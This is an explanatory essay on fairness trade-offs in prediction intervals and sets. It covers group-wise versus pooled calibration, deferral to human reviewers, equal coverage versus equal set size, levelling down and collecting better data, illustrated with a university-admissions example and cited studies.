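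### Why the uncertain cases come mostly from one group

An organisation can also let a model *abstain*, or give no prediction, when it is too uncertain. If a person then decides the case, researchers call this *deferral*. Suppose the university keeps its cutoff of 60, but an admissions officer reads the file of any student whose 90% interval contains 60. She reads files with predictions from 52.6 to 67.4 in group A, which is 36% of the group, and from 47.3 to 72.7 in group B, which is 67%. The rule is the same for everyone, but she reads a larger share of B's files because wider intervals contain the cutoff more often. About 260 in every 10,000 students from A get in without a review, compared with about two in every 10,000 from B.

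With the pooled margin of ± 10.4, the officer would read nearly the same share of files from each group (51% of A's and 52% of B's), but the automatic decisions would be less reliable for B. A student whose prediction is just low enough for automatic rejection would have a 9% chance of scoring 60 or more if she were in B, and a 1% chance if she were in A. With group-wise margins, this chance would be 5% in both groups.

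In *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off*, Tasar (2025) found the same conflict in six standard datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. A case went to review if its prediction set contained both outcomes. Group-wise calibration widened the gap in deferral rates in every dataset. In a German credit dataset, it sent 39.1% of one sex to review and 14.4% of the other, a gap of about 25 points. Under pooled calibration, the gap was 6 points. Tasar argues that equal coverage and equal deferral generally can't both hold when the outcome is more common in one group.

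Group-wise calibration changed the coverage gap less consistently, shrinking it in two datasets, leaving it the same in one and widening it in three, partly because margins from small groups are noisy. Tasar reports that the method reduced the coverage gap by 26% on average and increased the deferral gap by 143%. Simple averages of the six published results give a 6% reduction and an increase of about 172%, so the trade-off may be worse than Tasar reports. A standard fairness audit would not detect the difference between the two methods, because the model's error rates in each group were identical under both.

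Having few training cases can also raise a small group's deferral rate. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) observes that a model with a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups, which tend to be the minorities that fairness methods are meant to protect. It proposes deciding such cases by consistency with the broader groups those people belong to, and abstaining only if the evidence rules out every definite prediction.

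Unequal deferral can also have an innocent cause. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how students will answer mathematics questions and abstain on about a fifth of cases. Abstention rates were similar for boys and girls, but rose from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. The researchers think this is because older students get harder questions, and they don't regard the difference as unfair. That is reasonable if abstaining doesn't disadvantage students. But if every abstention delayed a student's next lesson, older students would be delayed more often, whatever the reason for the abstentions.

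### What abstention does to accuracy and outcomes

Setting aside uncertain cases makes the remaining predictions more accurate on average, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that the improvement can be very uneven across groups. They studied five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. When a model judged whether one sentence follows from another, keeping only the more confident half of its predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. When a model classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model set aside more cases.

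Abstention removes predictions with low confidence, whether they are right or wrong. Accuracy in a group rises only if abstention removes a larger share of the wrong predictions than of the right ones. In the worst groups, many of the wrong predictions were confident, so they stayed. For example, one model was meant to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, and such models can learn to rely on the tube. They then fail on patients with fluid but no tube, some of whom have not been diagnosed or treated. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions of confidence, abstaining steadily lowers accuracy in any group where the model is right less than half the time.

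This objection applies more to false confidence than to abstention. If a model's stated probabilities are correct within every group, and it answers only when the probability of being right is at least 80%, its answers will be right at least 80% of the time in each group. Accuracy therefore can't differ between groups by more than 20 points. As a remedy, the researchers trained models to perform about equally well in every group before letting them abstain. Abstention then improved accuracy in all groups, although the training requires group labels that many organisations don't have.

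Setting aside uncertain cases can make predictions more accurate without making outcomes more equal. In *FairlyUncertain*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on standard fairness datasets. In an income-prediction task, a model that made a prediction for everyone had an error rate of 22%, and the share of people who received a favourable prediction differed by 18 percentage points between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. The best method that set aside uncertain cases made predictions for 83% of people and cut the error rate to 18%, but the difference in favourable predictions was 19 points. Methods designed to equalize favourable predictions reduced the difference to as little as 3 points, with an error rate of 23%.

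Across the classification datasets, abstention sometimes narrowed the difference between groups and sometimes widened it, much as withholding predictions at random did. This isn't surprising, because if the recorded incomes of two groups differ, accurate predictions will differ too, and removing the uncertain cases doesn't change this. The result is evidence against abstention as a cure for unequal outcomes, but it doesn't show that abstention makes them worse.

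### Does review protect people or burden them?

The case for deferral is that a person may have information the model lacks. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that Madras and colleagues, who helped establish the field in 2018, presented deferral as a way to make the joint decisions of people and models more accurate and fairer. On this view, students in B benefit from having so many of their files read by a person, because the alternative is a cutoff that rejects most of B's strong students.

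In the running example, the results depend heavily on the officer. The table gives the number of mistakes per 1,000 students in each group if the officer reads every file whose group-wise interval contains 60. Strong students are those who will score 60 or more, and the officer is equally accurate for strong and weak students and across the two groups.

| Who decides the uncertain cases | Strong students rejected, A | Strong students rejected, B | All mistakes, A | All mistakes, B |
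|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cutoff, without review | 57 | 123 | 87 | 144 |
| An officer who is right 90% of the time | 17 | 22 | 40 | 74 |
| An officer who is right 80% of the time | 30 | 37 | 76 | 140 |
| An officer who is right 70% of the time | 43 | 52 | 112 | 207 |

Even the worst of these officers rejects far fewer strong students from B than the cutoff does, and nearly closes the gap with A. But she also admits many students who will score below 60, so she makes more mistakes in total than the cutoff. The cutoff is already right in about 79% of B's uncertain cases, because most of these students are below the standard and it rejects them. An officer has to be right more often than that to reduce mistakes overall. Whether review is good for B depends partly on whether it is worse to turn away a strong student or to admit one who may struggle.

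Reviewers may also be less accurate for one group. In Tasar's simulations, when reviewers were right 85% of the time for the group with more deferrals and 95% for the other, group-wise calibration increased the gap in final accuracy by up to 2.2 times. Those reviewers were simulated with random numbers and a fixed accuracy, and Liu and colleagues object that such a simulation doesn't show how people use the sets. Evidence from real people is scarce. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), existing benchmarks for medical imaging don't test fairness, deferral and clinicians' workload together.

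Deferral can also change how accurate reviewers are. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed that three common deferral methods pass on a disproportionate share of rare cases. In a set of chest X-rays where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, the methods were set to defer 10% of all cases but deferred between 38% and 48% of those with the condition. The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when those were the majority.

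Participants apparently expected a more even mix, and after many identical answers in a row they tended to switch when they shouldn't have. That explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and the categories were types of galaxy, not groups of people. But a review pile can easily be uneven too. Only about 27% of the students whose files the university's officer reads are strong, and an officer who expects half to be may admit too many. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven.

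Review also takes time. A deferred loan applicant may wait days or weeks and miss a favourable interest rate, and an employer may fill a post before a deferred job applicant is reviewed. If there are too few reviewers, some cases are never reviewed. The university's officer would have to read almost twice as many files from B as from A, so any backlog would fall mainly on B.

Sargeant and colleagues consider these burdens under the Equality Act 2010, the main British law against discrimination. A rule that withholds uncertain predictions applies to everyone, so it is unlikely to be direct discrimination. But it can be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. They argue that a group suffers such a disadvantage when its cases go more often to a slower and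 less consistent process. Reducing mistakes is a legitimate aim, but the organisation would need evidence that unaided people make fewer of them, since a reviewer deciding on a loan or predicting reoffending doesn't know the outcome either.

Sargeant and colleagues prefer what they call *selective friction*, in which the reviewer sees every prediction and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. Everyone goes through the same process, and the reviewer keeps the information in the prediction. But a lender might take the flag as a reason to reject someone the model had rated a good risk, though with some uncertainty. They cite research by Angelova and colleagues in which most human overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that friction is easier to defend in law, but that nobody yet knows whether it leads to better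 decisions.

Deferral protects applicants only when the reviewer has relevant information that the model lacks and enough time to use it. An officer may well meet that condition if she interviews applicants from B or calls their teachers. If she spends two minutes looking at the same test scores the model used, her decisions would mostly add delay and random errors of her own. To test its review, the university could have the officer record decisions on a random sample of current students' old application files, without seeing their later scores, and then compare her accuracy with the cutoff's in each group.

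## Should intervals be made equally wide, and by what means?

Group-wise calibration gives students in B correct but wide intervals, and in trials with human participants it made the benefits of prediction sets less equal. Some researchers therefore favour *equalized set size*, which requires every group's prediction sets to have the same average size. The matching standard for numerical intervals is equal average width. A university could meet this standard in several ways, some of which would help nobody.

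### Why equal coverage and equal size conflict

Covering 90% of each group requires a margin of ± 7.4 in A and ± 12.7 in B, so no single margin gives both groups 90% coverage. Using ± 7.4 for both would cover 90% of A and 66% of B, while using ± 12.7 would cover 99.6% of A and 90% of B.

Prediction sets are less straightforward. A conformal method scores how badly each possible label fits the case and includes the labels that score below a threshold. Two groups can share a threshold and still get sets of different average sizes, so groups with different thresholds might end up with sets of the same size. Gao and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain assumptions. The scores must vary continuously, and average set size must never fall when the threshold rises. There must also be a reference group such that, at the threshold that gives it 90% coverage, any group that needs a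 higher threshold already gets larger sets than it does. Raising that other group's threshold to reach 90% can't shrink its sets, so the sizes remain unequal when coverage is equal.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about the reference group, which can fail. Suppose men need a threshold of 0.6 and get 1.5 labels on average. Women would get only 1.3 labels at 0.6, but they need a threshold of 0.7, which raises their average to 1.5, so both standards are met. This would be a coincidence, so Gao and colleagues conclude only that the standards conflict in general.

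They also prove the reverse. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the average sizes of two groups' sets when coverage is equal, with λ₁ the smaller, and suppose a developer imposes a common size λ between them. Group 1 must get a higher threshold, which lifts its coverage above the stated level, and group 2 a lower one, which pushes its coverage below. The resulting gap satisfies

coverage gap ≥ κ₁(λ − λ₁) + κ₂(λ₂ − λ)

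Here κ is a lower bound on the coverage that a group gains or loses per unit change in size. It equals the lowest density of the group's scores between the old and new thresholds, divided by the fastest rate at which size grows over that range.

The bound also applies to numerical intervals. If everyone gets the pooled margin of ± 10.4, the common width is 20.8 points, compared with 14.7 in A and 25.5 in B under equal coverage. κ is 0.6 percentage points of coverage per point of width in A and 1.3 in B. The coverage gap must therefore be at least 0.6 × 6.1 + 1.3 × 4.7, or about 10 percentage points. The actual gap is 16 points, with coverage of 98% in A and 82% in B.

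Gao and colleagues measured the conflict in three tasks, at a stated level of 90%.

| Task | Shortest and longest average sets under equal coverage | Largest changes in coverage when average sizes are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations from biographies, by sex | 1.01 labels (men), 1.02 (women) | +0.2 points (men), −0.2 (women) |
| Language understanding, by genre | 1.14 (government documents), 1.40 (*Slate* magazine) | +4.6 (government documents), −3.1 (*Slate*) |
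| Occupations from photographs, by apparent age | 1.88 (younger), 2.71 (age unknown) | +2.6 (older), −4.2 (age unknown) |

In the biographies the conflict is real but trivial, because it amounts to only a hundredth of a label. One reason is that the classifier named the right occupation 89% of the time, so most sets contained a single label for either sex. Liu and colleagues used a weaker classifier for the same ten occupations, which was right 79% of the time, and their pooled sets averaged 1.68 labels. Longer sets leave more room for set length to differ between the sexes. A better model can therefore make the choice between the two standards much less important.

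### Older impossibility results

Gao and colleagues compare their theorems with results from the 2010s on risk scores, by Alexandra Chouldechova and by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. Chouldechova's result concerns a model that flags people as likely to have some outcome, such as reoffending. It follows from an identity that holds in every group:

odds that a flagged person reoffends = (share of reoffenders flagged ÷ share of others flagged) × odds of reoffending in the group

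Suppose half of one group and a fifth of another will reoffend, and the model flags 80% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in both groups. The error rates are equal, but 80% of flagged people in the higher-risk group will reoffend, compared with 50% in the lower-risk group. To make a flag indicate the same risk in both groups, the developer would have to make the error rates unequal.

In both the old and new results, the groups differ in some way that calibration can't change, and a developer who removes the difference from one measure finds it in another. The older results depend on unequal rates of the outcome, so they wouldn't apply to A and B, which have the same average score and the same spread of scores. The new results depend on unequal predictability. B's scores are harder to predict than A's, so the two groups' intervals can't have both equal coverage and equal width. Perfect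 prediction would remove both conflicts, and better prediction for B would at least reduce the conflict over intervals.

### Printing the same margin for everyone

The easiest way to get equal widths is to use the pooled margin of ± 10.4 for everyone. If the university labels every interval "90%", it misinforms students in B. It could instead print "98%" beside A's intervals and "82%" beside B's. Those labels would be accurate, but the percentages would then be unequal instead of the widths, and nobody would know any more about a student in B than before.

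Equal averages are also a doubtful target, because an average depends on who is in the group. Suppose a model predicts students' grades in an easy subject and a hard one. Group A's prediction sets average 1.2 labels in the easy subject and 3.2 in the hard one, while group B's average 1.1 and 3.1. If 80% of A takes the easy subject and 80% of B takes the hard one, the overall averages are 1.6 labels for A and 2.7 for B, even though B's sets are slightly smaller in both subjects. Equalizing the overall averages would shrink B's sets further and reduce B's coverage.

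Such reversals occur in real data. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Mondrian*, predicted occupations from five years of American survey records and compared men's and women's sets at each level of education. Each year, between 69 and 94 combinations of education and stated coverage showed a substantial gap in the opposite direction from the overall one. After they reweighted the records so that men and women had similar profiles, at most one combination a year did. But reweighting can hide a real problem. If the profiles include the model's own probabilities, and the model is unsure about women because it has poor information about them, matching on those probabilities removes that difference in uncertainty too.

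The same paper describes a method for narrowing the gaps between groups' prediction set sizes at each level of education while keeping the coverage guarantee for each sex or race. The method shifts the labels' scores before group-wise calibration, so that fewer labels enter the sets of whichever group has larger sets at that level. With almost no loss of coverage, it modestly reduced the largest gap in two tasks, from 0.180 to 0.142 labels for occupation and from 0.188 to 0.146 for income. The gap hardly changed in two other tasks.

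### Making the better predictions worse

The university can make both coverage and width equal by discarding information about A. If A's explained share falls from 0.8 to 0.4, its margin grows to ± 12.7, the same as B's. With the cutoff at 60, the chance of admission for a student in A who would score 65 then falls from 69% to 21%, and nobody in B gains anything.

Philosophers call this *levelling down*. According to the levelling-down objection, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces to Derek Parfit and others, reducing inequality is no improvement if it only makes the better-off worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods level down because they measure only the gap between groups. That gap can be closed by making one group worse off as well as by making the other better off.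 In medicine, levelling down can mean missing more cancers in one group so that the rates match. They add that levelling down shows too little concern for the people affected and wastes an opportunity to help the disadvantaged group.

They are directed against harm to one group that does nothing for the other, and whether A's loss is of that kind depends on how the university admits students. Suppose it has a fixed number of places and gives them to the students with the highest predicted scores. When A's predictions become less accurate, fewer students in A have very high predicted scores, so the university must lower its cutoff to about 58.3 to fill its places. Some students in B then gain, because the share of B admitted rises from 5.7% to 9.4%, and a student in B who would score 65 has a 32% chance of admission instead of 21%. But the average later score of everyone admitted falls from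 about 64 to 61.3, and the university has to ignore some of what it knows about A. If it wants more students from B, it can set a lower cutoff for B and still use that information.

A milder version leaves the predictions alone and reports each one with an interval of ± 12.7. Admissions don't change, but students in A get a less precise forecast than the university could give them, again with no benefit to B.

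Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum standards instead of equality. Their examples concern error rates and selection rates, but the idea also applies to intervals. The university might require every group's 90% margin to be below ± 11, on the grounds that a wider margin is too vague for planning a course of study. Group A already meets this standard. Group B fails it with the earlier tests but would meet it with the second test, which brings its margin to ± 10.4. The university would have to justify the limit of 11 points, but the argument would be about what students need from a forecast. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests another safeguard, equalizing benefits only as far as no group ends up worse off than it would be without any fairness requirement.

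### Calibrating by label

For prediction sets, Liu and colleagues recommend *label-clustered calibration*, which clusters the possible answers rather than the people. Occupations that are about equally hard for the model to recognize go into one cluster, and each cluster gets its own threshold from held-out cases. For a new case, the method compares each occupation's score with its cluster's threshold. Whichever cluster the true occupation belongs to, the set is guaranteed to contain it at least 90% of the time. The method does not require the person's sex or race.

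This can narrow size gaps between groups because groups often differ in their mix of labels. If more women than men have an occupation that the model recognizes easily, pooled calibration may give the sexes different set sizes for that reason alone. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap in average set size between two groups is at most the sum of

- the largest difference in average set size between labels in the same cluster,
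- the difference in average set size between the clusters with the longest and shortest sets, and
- the average difference in set size between members of the two groups who have the same true label.

The comparisons between labels and between clusters are within one of the groups. More clusters make the labels within each cluster more alike but leave fewer held-out cases for setting each threshold, so the differences between clusters grow. With biographies and voice recordings, the size gap between women and men, averaged over ten random splits, was smallest with two clusters. It was considerably larger with a single cluster, which is equivalent to pooled calibration.

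In simulations with language models as decision-makers, label clustering gave more equal gains for recordings and incomes than directly limiting set size did. For photographs, it increased the average set size from 2.62 labels to 2.92. Nobody has yet tested label clustering with human participants.

If the university predicted letter grades instead of scores, label clustering would do little for B. A and B have the same distribution of grades, so the whole gap in set size comes from students in B getting larger sets than students in A with the same grade. This happens because the university has weaker information about B's students, which grouping the grades differently wouldn't improve.

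### Better information about the worse-served group

Reich proposes supplying the missing information, an approach called *affirmative information*. In a simulation with an American census survey, a lender that knew only people's assets, debt and income approved creditworthy people less often if they had less education. Reich then gave the lender far more of the survey's variables for the less educated group only, including further details of household finances, food security, family structure and participation in social programmes. The average squared error for that group fell from 0.098, about what a lender would get by predicting the same chance of payment for everyone, to 0.092. Even with the extra variables, the predictions explained only about 6% of the variation.

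Reich compared the new data with affirmative action, which in the simulation meant lowering the cutoff for less educated applicants until creditworthy people in both groups had the same chance of approval. If the lender changed nothing else, the lower cutoff helped the less educated group more than the new data did. But it also reduced the share of loans that borrowers repaid, and the new data gave a higher share at every cutoff.

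A lender that makes less money may tighten its rules for everyone. Reich modelled this with a profit of

number of good loans − k × number of bad loans

so that one default cancels the gain from k good loans. Such a lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds k/(k + 1), which is 90% when k is 9. Once the lender had chosen its most profitable cutoffs, affirmative action made the two groups' chances meet in the middle. Creditworthy people in the less educated group gained modestly, and those in the more educated group lost. At a k of about 45, where the lender would need to be almost 98% sure of each borrower, no profitable loans remained. Affirmative information left the more educated group's chances about where they were. Except at the lowest values of k, it raised the less educated group's chances above the level they reached under affirmative action.

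For the students, the table shows what happens to B if the university either lowers B's cutoff until a student who would score 65 has the same 69% chance as in A, or keeps the cutoff and adds the second test.

| Policy for B | Chance of admission for a student who would score 65 | Share of B admitted | Average later score of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 60, earlier tests | 21% | 5.7% | 62.7 |
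| Cutoff of 53.6, earlier tests | 69% | 29% | 57.5 |
| Cutoff of 60, second test added | 42% | 9.8% | 63.7 |

The lower cutoff raises the strong student's chance of admission far more than the second test does, but only by also admitting many weaker students whom the university can't tell apart from her. The second test doubles her chance and slightly improves the intake. The two policies also work together, since a university with better records needs a smaller adjustment to the cutoff.

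Better information helps strong candidates most when the cutoff is high. When the cutoff is low, weak information leaves nearly everyone's prediction above it, and better information spreads the predictions out, so some fall below. If the cutoff were 40, a student in B who would score 45 would have a 95% chance of passing with the earlier tests and a 92% chance with the second test added. Reich notes the same limit for lenders that reject only the riskiest applicants.

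### What the extra data cost

Collecting data costs money, which Reich's profit calculation leaves out, and it also burdens the people who supply the data. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) recommends collecting more variables where they would help a model classify an unprivileged group. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that collecting them only from that group adds a "burden of surveillance" to its existing disadvantages, while the privileged group keeps its privacy. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, likewise criticize researchers for assuming without argument that collecting more data on marginalized people is a reasonable remedy.

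The 2019 paper already addresses this complaint by arguing that an organisation can always collect the variables from everyone. This spreads the burden but may preserve much of the gap in width. If the second test raised B's explained share to 0.6 and A's to 0.85, the margins would be ± 10.4 for B and ± 6.4 for A. B's intervals would be about 1.6 times as wide as A's, down from 1.7. Students in B would still be better off, and anyone who accepts the case against levelling down should count that as an improvement.

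Some methods need less intrusive data. *Fairness Without Harm* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose additional training cases so that the gap between groups shrinks without a loss of accuracy. It needs people's group labels only in a small validation set. But more cases can't make up for a missing test.

Refusing to collect data doesn't fully protect privacy either. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reports that forcing a model to narrow accuracy gaps using existing data makes it memorize more about individuals in the unprivileged group, which puts their privacy at greater risk. The risk was higher when the group had fewer records and when the original gap was larger. Collecting more cases may therefore be safer for privacy than imposing a fairness constraint on a small sample.

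The hardest objection is that new variables and outcomes can carry past discrimination and poverty into a model's predictions. Cooper and Abrams discuss American lenders that refused loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. A model trained on those labels would reproduce the discrimination as a difference in risk, and more records of the same kind would narrow its intervals without making its predictions any less wrong. Reich's variables, such as food insecurity and use of social programmes, may help predict missed bills, but a lender that uses them could penalize people for having been poor. American law also forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants because their income comes from public assistance, so a real lender might not be free to use every variable in the simulation. Before adding a variable, a developer should check that it improves predictions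 of the outcome people care about, and not just of a record that past decisions distorted.

### Who should choose, and for what use

Gao and colleagues decline to say which standard is fairer. Liu and colleagues advise developers to prioritise small gaps in size between groups, but also to decide before building a system which criteria they can't compromise on, and to measure both coverage and size. Cooper and Abrams want researchers to state such value judgements openly. A developer can work out how each standard would disadvantage each group, but that doesn't give it the authority to decide which group should be disadvantaged. The organisation that uses the predictions knows what they are for and has to answer for the results, so it is better placed to choose, provided that it consults people from the affected groups and publishes its reasons. Where the stakes are high, as in medicine or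 lending, a regulator could set a minimum standard for coverage or width that every group's intervals must meet.

If the university sends each student a forecast to help her plan, and nobody else acts on it, equalized coverage is the better standard. She relies on the stated 90%, and a narrower range that is wrong more often would only mislead her.

If the university ranks applicants for scarce places without using the ends of the intervals, neither standard affects who gets in. Making the intervals equally wide would then not help students in B, who need better information, a different cutoff, or a review by someone who knows more about them.

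The choice is hardest when the intervals or sets assist a human expert. The human trials support considering set size, but they counted all mistakes as equally bad. Equal coverage matters more in screening patients for a dangerous disease, while small sets may be more useful to someone sorting routine applications. A hospital or employer could calibrate the sets both ways, test each version with its own staff on past cases, and compare how often the staff make serious mistakes about each group.
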